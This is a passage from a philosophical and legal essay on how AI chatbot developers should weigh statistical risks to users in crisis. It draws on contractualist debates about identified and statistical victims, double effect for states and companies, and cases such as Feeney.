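OpenAI has published more about conversations on suicide than it had to. In October 2025, it estimated that about 1.2 million of its reported 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it reported that its new model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version.

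The 9% figure comes from test conversations that are harder than average traffic, and a reply can break the company's rules without making anyone worse off. Taking 9% of 1.2 million therefore does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people in crisis every week.

OpenAI therefore has good statistical knowledge that some people in crisis will get replies it considers bad, but not necessarily that some will die as a result. Its position is closer to that of the company that gave even odds to bad replies being harmless, though nobody outside OpenAI can say what odds its staff would give. This points a prosecutor towards recklessness or negligence, both of which depend on whether the risk was justified.

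OpenAI's reported reductions in bad replies are also hard to interpret, because they are relative to its own earlier results. A 65% fall could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and at ChatGPT's scale the difference would affect many people.

Such improvements show that a better system was possible, and a grieving family might ask why it did not come sooner. Under the US federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was at fault before, but can use it to show that the measure was feasible if the defendant disputes this. People would be slower to fix things if every repair could be used to prove they were at fault, which is much the same as the reason for not punishing companies that run tests.

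Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards may change the kind of knowledge it has, because they carry notes about a particular user's warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Suppose a note records that a man has described a plan to kill himself, and an automated check then rates his danger as high. The company's systems now contain a warning about one person, whose risk may be thousands of times the average user's. If an employee reads the warning and does nothing, the argument about tunnels and delivery vans no longer helps the company. If only software has processed it, the company can say that nobody knew, as OpenAI could about the Florida gunman's messages. But it built the check to find users in this much danger, so it would have to explain why it had not planned what to do when the check found one.

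## Do people who cannot yet be identified have weaker claims?

In a 1968 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling compared danger to a particular person with deaths that are only forecast, like the two a year in the crisis chatbot example. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, many strangers will send small donations. But if Massachusetts hospitals will get slightly worse without a sales tax, and a few more patients will die as a result, he thought few people would offer money.

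The girl is an identified victim, because people can single her out when they decide whether to help. The patients are statistical victims, because at that point people know only how many to expect, not who they will be.

### Experiments on identified victims

Heinzerling doubted that people care more about victims they can identify. The effect is hard to test, because identifying someone usually means revealing a name, an age or a face, and people may respond to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided the problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen. In their laboratory study of 76 students, every player received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a draw. Those who kept their tokens could share them with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give and others drew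 it afterwards, but nobody learned who the number belonged to. Players who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

They then tried something similar with 234 people in Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. A letter asked them to help build a house for one of four needy families. When the letter said that the charity had already chosen the family, without saying which, people gave $2.93 on average. When it said that the charity would choose later, they gave $2.33.

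*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) suggested that people give because of an immediate feeling, which an identified victim is more likely to arouse. But in a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley found that identifying the victim had only a slight effect on average, and Maier and colleagues found no effect when they repeated one of the 2007 paper's experiments with a larger sample.

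Not knowing who someone is can also affect how people judge harm to them. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked 464 Americans about a pilot who could kill an Islamic State weapons maker in a farmhouse, but only by also killing a second person there. If the second person was an innocent farmer, 24.2% said the pilot should fire. If nothing was known about the second person, 58.5% did. Participants also thought the unknown person was more deserving of death than the farmer, apparently because many of them assumed he was an enemy. A manager might similarly assume that the unknown people who will get bad replies are misusing the product, and worry about them less.

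### Justifying a risk to each person

These experiments do not show whether it is right to give identified people priority. Much of the philosophical debate about this takes place within contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and small objections from many people do not add up to a large one. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes for millions of viewers. Scanlon concludes that we should rescue Jones, because each viewer's objection is trivial.

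How to compare objections is less clear when nobody knows who will be harmed. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes two versions of contractualism. In the ex ante version, people object based on their prospects beforehand, so a small chance of death supports only a small objection. In the ex post version, they object based on what a principle will foreseeably do to someone, and whoever dies can object to the whole loss.

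Suppose an official must release toxic gas from a tank before the tank explodes and kills thousands of people. Option A is to release it over a city of a million people, giving each of them an independent 1 in 500,000 risk of death. Option B is to release it in a valley, where it will certainly kill one man, Tom, who cannot get out in time. The official doesn't aim at anyone's death in either case.

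On the ex ante version, Tom can object to certain death, while each city resident's objection is only 1/500,000 as strong. On this version, the official should therefore choose option A, even though it will kill two people on average and option B will kill one.

The ex post version is harder to apply, because there is a 14% chance that nobody in the city will die. If the official treats a death there as foreseeable and gives it full weight, people on each side can object to a death, and the larger expected number of deaths can break the tie in favour of option B. Some ex post contractualists give full weight only to harm that is certain to happen to someone. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that this makes too much depend on tiny chances. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets hurt, it should hardly matter that the coin might land on its edge and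 spare them both.

Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should instead discount each possible victim's objection by the chance that there will be such a victim. In the city, the chance of at least one death is 86%, of at least two 59%, and of at least three 32%. The strongest of these objections is still slightly weaker than Tom's, so a theory that compares only single objections would favour option A. If the official is allowed to add together objections to the same kind of harm, the chances of a first death, a second death and so on add up to two, and option B is better.

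### Gambles that are good for everyone

In option A, the only benefit the city's residents get in return for their risk is safety from the explosion, which option B would also give them. The ex ante version looks more attractive when everyone at risk also stands to gain. Johann Frick, one of its main defenders, imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first will save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die.

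Ex post contractualism seems to require the first vaccine, because a dead child has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick thinks we should choose the second. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains why, using the example of a child called Ann. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to her, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine gives her an expected value of 8, and the second 9.99. Anyone choosing for Ann's sake alone would pick the second, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If Ann then died, we could still say we had done what was best for her on the evidence we had.

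A chatbot company could defend its release in this way if the chatbot helps people enough. Suppose that each good reply from the crisis chatbot lowers a person's risk of death by 1 in 50,000. For someone about to start a conversation, the 99% chance of a good reply lowers the risk by 19.8 in a million, while the 1% chance of a bad one raises it by 2 in a million. On balance, her risk falls by 17.8 in a million, so she has no reason to wish the company had never released the chatbot. But if the company could have halved the bad replies at little cost, she could still object that it did not, because fewer bad replies would have lowered her risk further.

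James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also recommends the ex ante version, because he thinks the ex post version would make most public policy hard to justify. He adds that what an agent must consider depends partly on what the agent can know. A driver going to the shops may reasonably ignore the tiny chance of killing someone, but a regulator who can see the pattern over thousands of trips may have to take it into account. A chatbot developer is more like the regulator, because it sees the failure rate across a million conversations.

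### Victims whose fate is already settled

Reibetanz thinks that the ex ante version gives too much weight to our not knowing who will be harmed. In one of her cases, which Suikkanen discusses, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one mine. One of them is certain to hit it and be badly injured. You can find the mine with a detector, but the weather is so bad that you will catch pneumonia if you do, which is a tenth as harmful as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of a harm ten times as bad as yours, so on the ex ante version each labourer's objection is only a tenth as strong as yours, and you don't have to look for the mine.

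James replies that each labourer's risk is large enough to make this a case of easy rescue. That may be true of a hundred labourers, but it would not be true of a million sharing one mine.

Rüger presses the same objection with a third vaccine from Frick's article. It would protect 999,000 children, but 1,000 identified children have a gene that makes it useless for them. Frick thinks we may not choose this vaccine, because each of those 1,000 can object to certain death. Rüger then supposes that tests have shown that exactly 1,000 children have the gene, but a computer failure has erased their names. As far as we know, every child now has a 0.1% chance of death, so Frick must allow the vaccine. Rüger thinks that losing the names cannot make the vaccine permissible, because the same number of children will die either way.

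In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other twenty-five, their thick glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will disfigure everyone in those boxes, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante version of contractualism, you should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box.

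Rüger concludes that ex ante contractualists are adding up different people's losses, which contractualists set out to avoid. The arithmetic supports him. Twenty-five losses of 0.5 come to 12.5, which is more than the 10 that one hostage would lose by dying, and dividing both totals by 26 gives each hostage's expected loss. He favours an amended ex post version of contractualism, although he admits finding Frick's argument about Ann "very seductive".

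Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante version while giving doomed people their full objection. He uses cases by Michael Otsuka in which the government must release a hazard over either Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. In the first case, the Californian who would die has a genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that person is. In the second, a roulette wheel would pick the victim at random. Otsuka thinks we should choose Florida in both cases, because we know that choosing California would kill a real person.

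Steuwer agrees only about the first case. The Californian with the predisposition already exists and would certainly die, so that person can object to certain death even though we cannot name them. Before the wheel spins, no particular person is certain to die, and every Californian has only a very weak objection. Steuwer judges each person's objection by the objective chance they face, which may be very different from the decision-maker's estimate.

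Suppose the crisis chatbot always replies badly to the 1% of people who write in a particular dialect, rather than failing at random. Each of them then has a 1 in 5,000 risk of death instead of 1 in 500,000. Steuwer's view implies that each also has an objection a hundred times as strong, even if the company has never noticed the pattern, and this seems right.

More strangely, Steuwer's view means that the company could weaken these people's objections by making the chatbot fail at random, even if this prevented no deaths. Spreading a risk more fairly may be worth something, but it is hard to believe that it matters as much as the view implies. The view also depends on chance being a real feature of the world, rather than only a reflection of what we know. Frick treats all the probabilities in his cases as the second kind, and Rüger doubts that the first kind exists.

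### One certain death against many small risks

The ex ante version gives its least plausible results when statistical deaths greatly outnumber identified ones. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers for death. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected, so the ex ante version implies that Ted has by far the strongest claim and that we should save him, which Francis finds impossible to accept.

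Frick does not accept it either. He holds that people's individual objections are only one part of morality, and that we also have reasons to make people better off, which can justify saving the 800. Francis replies that these reasons would then have to explain on their own why 800 deaths outweigh one death but millions of headaches do not, and that any theory that managed this would leave little use for ex ante objections in such cases.

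Francis's own proposal separates two questions that the standard versions treat as one. How much a claim weighs depends on the probability of the harm, but whether it counts at all against a much stronger claim depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened. A headache never counts against a death, but a small risk of death does. In the gas example, the residents' million claims therefore count against Tom's, and together they weigh twice as much, so the official should choose option B.

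The proposal also covers disasters that will probably never happen. In another of Francis's cases, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 risk that all eight million New Yorkers will die together. The usual ex ante and ex post versions both favour the Texans. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people on average.

Suikkanen keeps the ex post version but lets people object to the risks they have lived under as well as to the harm they suffer. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain about the danger. If it does fire, Smith has been wronged by both the risk and the harm. In the vaccine case, a child who dies can object to her death and to having faced a small risk of it. A child who gets the first vaccine can object to a paralysed leg and to having had no chance of avoiding it. If the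 complaint about having had no chance is strong enough, the paralysed child's two complaints together can outweigh the dead child's, and we may choose the riskier vaccine.

But Suikkanen's theory does not specify how strong a complaint about risk is. He says that some version of the theory will match whatever the right principles turn out to be. This protects it from counterexamples, but a developer who does not already know the right answer cannot use the theory to find it.

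In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) uses the ex post version of contractualism to defend giving identified people some priority. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same. Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification only to actual people. You know that the person in front of you exists, but the box may be empty, in which case firing the revolver would endanger a real person without protecting anyone.

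The argument is less persuasive if there is someone in the box, because that person has just as much to lose, whatever doubts you had about whether they existed. In any case, the argument would not help the crisis chatbot company, because although it may be unsure whether anyone will die this year, it has no serious doubt that people in crisis will use its product.

### An ambulance that cannot stop

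Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante version, though Frick's work later helped to change his mind. He worried about rules that improve everyone's prospects but turn out terribly for a few people. Suppose a country selects a few citizens at random and forces them to take part in dangerous medical experiments. If the research saves enough lives, the rule might improve everyone's prospects, and under the ex ante version nobody could then reasonably reject it.

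Frick answers with what he calls a decomposition test. If a plan involves several voluntary actions, the people carrying it out must be able to justify each action, when they take it, to everyone affected. By the time the researchers are ready to begin the experiment, they know who their subject is and that she is unwilling. They cannot tell her that the experiment is a good gamble for her, so the plan fails the test.

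Kamm's ambulance is a harder case. A town might save more lives overall if its ambulance never stopped for pedestrians, because its patients would reach hospital sooner. A driver who saw a pedestrian and drove on would fail Frick's test, since she could not justify her choice to the pedestrian. So the town builds an ambulance that cannot stop for pedestrians. Nobody then takes a voluntary action when the ambulance kills a pedestrian, so the test, read literally, no longer applies at that moment.

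Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it can be permissible to program a machine to do what a person on the spot may not. In their main example, a medical robot is treating three unconscious patients for a disease that will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form will spare a different patient and kill the other two. A drug would save those two but kill the one who would have lived. Once doctors know which form has developed, giving the drug means killing a healthy patient to save two others, which most people think is wrong. But if they must program the robot before anyone knows the form, programming it to give the drug reduces each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

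To support this, they imagine three separate drugs, each affecting only one patient. If nobody knows which form the disease has taken, a doctor should surely give Ali his drug, because it halves his chance of death. The same is true of the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the original drug.

Francis and Karhu reject the argument that we should refuse the drug now because we already know we would refuse it whichever form developed. They reply that such reasoning would rule out too much. Delivering millions of aspirins for minor headaches is bound to cause a few fatal traffic accidents. Most of us would save a life rather than cure any number of headaches, but we don't think the deliveries should stop.

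Their argument covers machines that behave as their programmers intend, and it is strongest when the harmful act itself helps improve everyone's chances. Without the lethal drug, two of the three patients would die. But a chatbot's bad replies do nothing to make its good replies possible. The company can say only that it does not know how to get the good ones without some bad ones.

### Applying Frick's test to a chatbot

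As with the ambulance, nobody at the crisis chatbot company makes a decision at the moment of a bad reply, although by then the person at risk is a particular user. When the company releases the model, or later decides not to change it, it does not know who will get the next bad reply, so it can give every user the same justification. On a literal reading, the company passes Frick's test.

This test seems too easy to pass, since a developer could automate whichever stage would have failed it. Under a stricter test, a person who knew everything the system had processed would have to be able to justify its response to that user. Kamm's ambulance fails this stricter test, and so does the competitor's experiment of withholding a helpline number from 1% of people in crisis. A counsellor could not justify keeping the number from a caller who had never agreed to take part, even though the results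 might benefit everyone in the long run.

The stricter test is unreasonable if we apply it to every mistake. A counsellor could never justify sending a reply they could see was harmful, so the test would rule out any chatbot that ever failed, however many people it helped. It makes more sense to apply the test to responses that a developer built in deliberately, or left in place after learning what triggers them. If the company knows that its chatbot misstates the lethal dose whenever someone mentions a certain medicine, it can no longer call this an unpredictable error. It has in effect decided what those users will be told, and it should be able to justify that decision to one of them.

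### Deciding before the victim is known

If people's claims grow stronger once we can identify them, we may have a reason to act before we can. Kowalczyk (2022) shows how awkward this is in *People in Suitcases*. A trolley is heading for two people trapped in suitcases, and a third is in a suitcase on a footbridge above. Toppling that suitcase onto the track would stop the trolley. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so toppling it reduces each person's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, even though it uses the person on the bridge as a means. Kowalczyk considers people who would topple the suitcase now but would refuse if they knew who was inside.

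Suppose the lever is so rusty that you must push it from noon until 1.15, and at one o'clock everyone will find out who is where. Someone with this attitude will start at noon and stop at one. The two people on the track will still die and the person on the bridge will have been frightened for nothing, so anyone who foresees this will not start.

In a second version, the lever works instantly, and you can push it at noon or wait until one. If you push it at noon, the two survivors must listen to the victim scream in agony for an hour. You know you would refuse to push at one, so you push at noon. The survivors would have been better off if you had waited and then pushed, but you made them suffer so that you could act before you knew whom you were killing.

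Caspar Hare takes a more moderate position. He thinks you should topple the suitcase if you don't know who is inside, but may either topple it or leave it if you do know, because your reasons on each side may then be too different to rank. Kieran Setiya objects that knowing who is inside would make no difference if the people were exact duplicates or complete strangers. Kowalczyk adds that Hare's position still allows someone to start pushing the rusty lever and then stop. Kowalczyk concludes that we should stop thinking it matters whether we know who is in the suitcase, and accept a more consequentialist morality on which we may topple it in either case.

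Training a system in advance is one way to lock the lever at noon. On Frick's and Hare's views, a developer could have a reason to do this, because it might later feel unable to carry out a policy that had been in everyone's interest. Steuwer's view supports acting early only if chance has not yet settled who will die, and not if the victims' fates are settled and only their names are unknown. Ex post contractualists such as Rüger and Otsuka see no advantage in acting early in either case, because they think learning a victim's name does not strengthen that person's claim. Their view also gives no one a reason to avoid learning the name.

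The view that knowing who is in danger creates no new obligations has a practical advantage. If it did create them, a developer might avoid building safeguards that identify users at risk, just as it might avoid tests that measure harm.

A commitment that protects whoever turns out to be in danger is easier to defend. For example, the company could decide at release that the chatbot will always offer to connect a user to a trained person when the company's checks find that the user is at very high risk. This improves everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be at risk, and it would be easy to justify later to the user it applies to.

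### What the people who are harmed are owed

The ex ante version has a further problem once somebody has been hurt. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. He loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people live in places like his, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be injured. Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante version, thinks air travel is permissible only if airlines take proper care and people like Jeb can claim compensation.

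Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists are not entitled to this second condition. If Jeb's objection to air travel was only to a one-in-a-million risk, he should be owed correspondingly little. Suppose $1 million would be fair compensation for an arm. Giving $1 to each of the ten million people beforehand would cost the same as giving $1 million to each of the ten who are injured, and it would fully answer each person's objection. When Jeb loses his arm, the airline could tell him that it has already paid. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

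An ex ante contractualist could reply that almost anyone in Jeb's position would rather have a promise of $1 million if they are injured than $1 now, since the money would be far more useful after an injury. A principle that included the promise would therefore give everyone better prospects. This is a good argument for compensation, but it makes Jeb's claim depend on the promise's value as insurance. Most people would say that the airline owes him the money because he lost his arm.

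Ex post contractualists can say this directly, because they base Jeb's objection on the injury itself. Compensation can also make their theory less restrictive, since a properly compensated victim has less to object to. Steuwer's view has the odder implication that, if compensation follows the strength of people's objections, two users with the same injury could be owed different amounts depending on whether the system failed them because of their dialect or by chance. Francis's proposal is about choosing between options and leaves compensation open. Zameska's argument also leaves it open, although an injured person is certainly an actual person to whom others owe a justification.

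In the crisis chatbot example, the people with the strongest claims are dead, and money can only go to their families. Suppose $5 million would be a fair payment for each death. The company could pay that to two families a year, or give each of its million users in crisis $10 beforehand. Either would cost $10 million, but only the first would do much for the people who had lost someone.

In practice, the company could rarely tell which two deaths its chatbot had caused, because far more than two of the 10,000 people who got bad replies might die by suicide, and most of those who did might have died anyway. The company could instead pay $1,000 to each of the 10,000, or to their families, for the 1 in 5,000 risk of death that each bad reply added. This too would cost $10 million. Suikkanen's view partly supports this scheme, because he thinks people can object to a serious risk even if they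 come to no harm. But the two families whose relatives would have lived without the bad replies would get the same $1,000 as everyone else. They would have good reason to find that inadequate, even if the company could not identify them.

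## Does the distinction apply to organisations that set rules for many people?

In 1995 the US Congress repealed the federal speed limits, and several states then let people drive faster. Lee's *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* cites a study that attributed 12,545 road deaths over the following decade to the repeal. Congress did not intend those deaths, but it could have predicted that some people would die, though not who. The crisis chatbot company is in a similar position, because it also chooses a general policy under which a few strangers will die.

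The legal philosopher David Enoch argues that double effect, which philosophers developed mainly for individuals, does not apply to governments. If he is right, it may not apply to large companies either.

### Enoch's argument about the state

In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007), Enoch doubts that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm matters in itself for anyone, but he thinks the case against the distinction is much stronger for states.

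He first separates two things the distinction might refer to, the agent's state of mind and the causal structure, meaning whether the harm helps to produce the good result or only accompanies it. These can give different answers about the same case. If the deaths near the tactical bomber's factory happen to break the enemy's morale and end the war, they help to produce the victory, although the bomber never intended them.

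Enoch argues that causal structure has no moral weight of its own. If someone already knows how many people will die under each option, Enoch thinks it would be inappropriate for her to ask whether the deaths will cause the good result or merely accompany it. He also discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five people, so that diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man and stops. The extra track makes hitting him a means rather than a side effect, but many people think it doesn't affect whether one may divert the trolley.

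A follower of Quinn could answer that "Will I be using anyone?" is an appropriate question. Enoch considers a similar answer about rights. He agrees that people should ask whether they will violate someone's rights, but says that defenders of the distinction must then explain why we have a right against intended harm and not against foreseen harm, which brings back the original problem.

The next premise concerns whether a state can have intentions. It can if having an intention means making decisions and sticking to them, but not if it requires conscious experience, since presumably "there is nothing it is like to be France". Even if states have intentions, these may lack whatever makes a person's intentions morally important. Enoch adds that people often decide that a state is responsible for something before they attribute an intention to it. They cannot then use that intention to show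 that the state is responsible.

The last premise is that a state is responsible for looking after the people its policies affect. A private person may sometimes say that a foreseen harm was not really her concern, because she has her own life to lead, but the same excuse from a state sounds like an evasion. Enoch concludes that the distinction has no intrinsic weight for states. A government that wants people to die may still be more dangerous than one that doesn't, but only because it will probably cause more deaths.

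The responsibility premise seems the strongest, but on its own it proves less than Enoch wants. Oakley and Cocking argue that an individual can be equally responsible for two harms without the harms being equally wrong, and the same is true of states.

### What a state may trade

Most replies to this kind of argument come from the debate about capital punishment. In 2005 the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter murder, a government that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. They took no position on whether executions deter murder. Carol Steiker answered that a state kills purposefully when it executes someone, but is at most knowing or reckless about the lives lost when it does not.

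Lee thinks this answer is incomplete. Suppose only twenty Picassos are left, and a friend has stolen nineteen. He plans to take them out on a yacht in a storm, but will return them if you destroy the twentieth. Destroying a painting on purpose is worse than losing one through carelessness, but that does not settle whether you should destroy one to save nineteen. Lee also doubts that a state with a duty to protect its citizens can excuse itself by saying it foresaw their murders but did not intend them.

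But Lee does not conclude that the state should just minimise deaths. He compares the state to a summer camp whose staff must get a parent's permission before giving a child medicine, except in an emergency. The parent knows this condition will sometimes leave the child worse off, but the staff must still follow it because they have charge of the child only on those terms. Similarly, Lee argues, a government may hold the sole right to punish people only if it proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt and punishes nobody more than they deserve.

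This is a good reply to anyone who would let a government trade lives freely. But it does not justify the distinction between intention and foresight, because a ban on convicting people on weak evidence applies whatever the officials intend.

Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, comes closer to showing that the distinction applies to such organisations. Lawyers usually take the criminal standard of proof to require at least 90% certainty. If every conviction rested on exactly that much certainty, 100 of every 1,000 people convicted would be innocent. The state therefore expects to punish innocent people without knowing who they are. Walen holds that the state wrongs each of them but still acts permissibly and blamelessly, provided it has used the morally correct standard. Walen also holds that the state owes them compensation if it discovers the mistake. A chatbot company could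 likewise owe something to a person its system harmed, even if releasing the system was justified.

Walen also limits what the state may consider when it sets the standard of proof. Punishing people may deter others, and prison keeps dangerous people away from the public, but he thinks these benefits count only once the state has established that a person deserves punishment. If they could count earlier, the standard might in some cases fall well below a 50% probability of guilt, and the state would then lock up people who were probably innocent to make everyone else safer.

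This suggests an answer to Enoch's claim about inappropriate questions. A parliament considering a lower standard of proof surely ought to ask whether it would be punishing innocent people in order to protect the rest. That question still matters even if parliament knows how many innocent people courts would convict under each standard. The question is about the policy's rationale, so parliament can ask it without deciding whether a state has a mind.

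### Whether officials' reasons matter to the people they govern

Seana Shiffrin has similarly proposed understanding intention as the rationale for an act rather than as an official's state of mind. Others hold that the attitudes behind a law matter because the law expresses them.

Brinkmann (2017) largely sides with Enoch in *Political Anti-Intentionalism*. He imagines religious fanatics who win a fair election and design a much better welfare system. They follow every procedure, listen to objections and offer reasons that everyone could accept, but their real aim is to bring about the Kingdom of God. Brinkmann thinks their reform is fully legitimate. He agrees that citizens might reasonably fear what the fanatics will do next, but thinks the threat of injustice, not the intention itself, would then undermine their legitimacy. He removes that threat from the example by supposing that secular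 liberals control the executive and run the system faithfully.

Brinkmann applies the same view to a harder case, a law that makes people pass a competence test before they can vote. Such a test would disproportionately exclude poor people and members of minorities, and some politicians might propose it for that reason. Brinkmann thinks this motive alone would not make the law illegitimate, although the law's effects might. Garrett (2018), by contrast, argues in *Unconstitutionally Illegitimate Discrimination* that courts should strike down government acts that rest on discriminatory motives, because such motives damage the government's legitimacy.

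A voter excluded by such a test seems to have an extra complaint if the test's only purpose was to exclude her. Brinkmann can accept much of this, because he allows that a bad intention might make a policy less just without making it illegitimate, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

### Which premises hold for a company

Enoch's argument about causal structure applies to companies as well as states. His doubt about whether a state has a mind also extends to companies, since courts attribute guilty minds to them only through special rules. A small firm whose founder makes every decision may be an exception, because her intentions are effectively the firm's.

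The premise about responsibility is harder to transfer from governments to companies. A government must have some policy on crime, and it owes protection to everyone in its territory. A company can decide not to release a chatbot, and has no general duty to prevent suicide. But once it knows that a million conversations a year are with people in crisis, it has taken on some responsibility for how its product treats them, and it cannot disregard their deaths merely because it didn't intend them.

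In other ways a company has less freedom than a government. Nobody elected it to decide which risks some people should bear for the benefit of others. Its users can sometimes leave, but bystanders, such as the people shot at Florida State University, never agreed to its terms.

One of Brinkmann's examples shows when a company's aims might stop mattering. Publicus announces that he has no respect for Smith, a coffee shop worker, and would hurt him for slight enjoyment. He then sends a robot to buy his coffee. Smith knows the robot can only queue, order, wait and pay. Brinkmann thinks Publicus was wrong to make the announcement, but that it was permissible to send the robot because it threatens nobody.

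A chatbot with a fixed policy resembles the robot, because it gives the same replies whatever its developer hopes will happen. But a company that hosts a chatbot keeps changing it. If the company wants users to depend on its chatbot, it has a reason to make the next version harder to leave. Users therefore have good reason to care about the company's aims even when the current version is harmless.

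### Feeney and the veterans of Massachusetts

American courts consider the aims behind general rules in constitutional cases. In Personnel Administrator v Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that ranked any veteran who passed the civil service examination for a state job above every non-veteran applicant, however high the non-veteran's marks.

In 1971 Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest mark in an examination for a state job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The law put five male veterans ahead of her, and a veteran with a lower mark got the job. Two years later she came third in another examination, and the law put her behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had lower marks. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men.

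A lower court had found the harm to women too inevitable to be unintended. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that awareness of the consequences was not enough. Feeney had to show that the legislature had chosen or reaffirmed the law at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to women. The majority accepted that the aim was to reward veterans, and two of its members added that the law also disadvantaged nearly 1.9 million men, compared with about 3 million women.

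The counterfactual test supports this conclusion. If half of all veterans had been women, a legislature that wanted to reward veterans would have had no reason to repeal the law. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that when a law's foreseeable effects are this lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. He pointed out that the state could have rewarded veterans in ways that did less harm to women.

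The Court used Feeney's words again in Vacco v Quill (1997), when it upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. Three dying patients and three doctors had argued that the ban was irrational, because the state let doctors withdraw life support or give painkillers that might hasten death. The Court replied that the law distinguishes acts done because of a result from acts done in spite of it. According to *In Incognito* (Lyons, 2005), this was the first time American law had explicitly relied on double effect. Only seven earlier decisions had used the term in its philosophical sense, and none had based its ruling on the principle. Lyons argues that courts had nevertheless regularly used the same reasoning without naming it.

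Lyons is right that the reasoning is similar, but Feeney applies only part of double effect. Once the Court had decided that the harm to women was unintended, the law needed only to be a rational way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Double effect would also require a serious enough reason for the harm, and many modern versions would require a search for a less harmful alternative, as Marshall wanted. Double effect could therefore prohibit a law that passes Feeney's test.

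Scholars also disagree about which intentions should count. Hellman (2024) argues that only an intent to harm matters under the equal protection clause, the part of the US Constitution applied in Feeney. On her view, a state may aim to increase racial diversity through a policy that does not mention race, because the state does not intend to harm anybody.

That clause restricts governments, so people could not use it against a private developer whose chatbot harmed them. But its test could still help describe what a developer has done. Suppose a company learns that its tutoring chatbot discourages pupils who write in dialect, and keeps it running because correcting it would be expensive. The company has reaffirmed its policy in spite of the harm. If it instead keeps the chatbot running because those pupils are expensive to serve and it wants them to give up, it has reaffirmed the policy because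 of the harm.

### Double effect as advice for managers

Monge and Hsieh (2020), in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, think that the reasoning behind double effect can help managers make ordinary commercial decisions, since the law cannot anticipate every harmful practice and officials do not always enforce it well. Monge and Hsieh apply this reasoning to payday loans, market competition and the imposition of risk.

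Payday loans are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Monge and Hsieh argue that double effect helps explain why payday lending is exploitative. If a lender makes money only when its customers cannot repay on time and have to keep renewing their loans, their difficulties are part of its plan, much as users' dependence is part of the companion company's plan. An ordinary bank also knows that some borrowers will fall behind, but it would be better off if they all paid.

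The distinction can also separate fair from unfair competition. A baker who makes better bread may foresee that the bakery across the road will close. If he instead sells at a loss until it closes, so that he can then raise his prices, his plan depends on its closing.

The distinction is harder to apply to imposed risk, because companies rarely want the people they endanger to get hurt. Yet a company can intend to expose people to a risk without intending the harm. Suppose it releases an unfinished chatbot to people in crisis to see where the chatbot fails. It hopes nobody will be hurt, but its plan requires people in danger to use something unreliable. That seems harder to justify than releasing the same chatbot to help them, even if the risk is the same.

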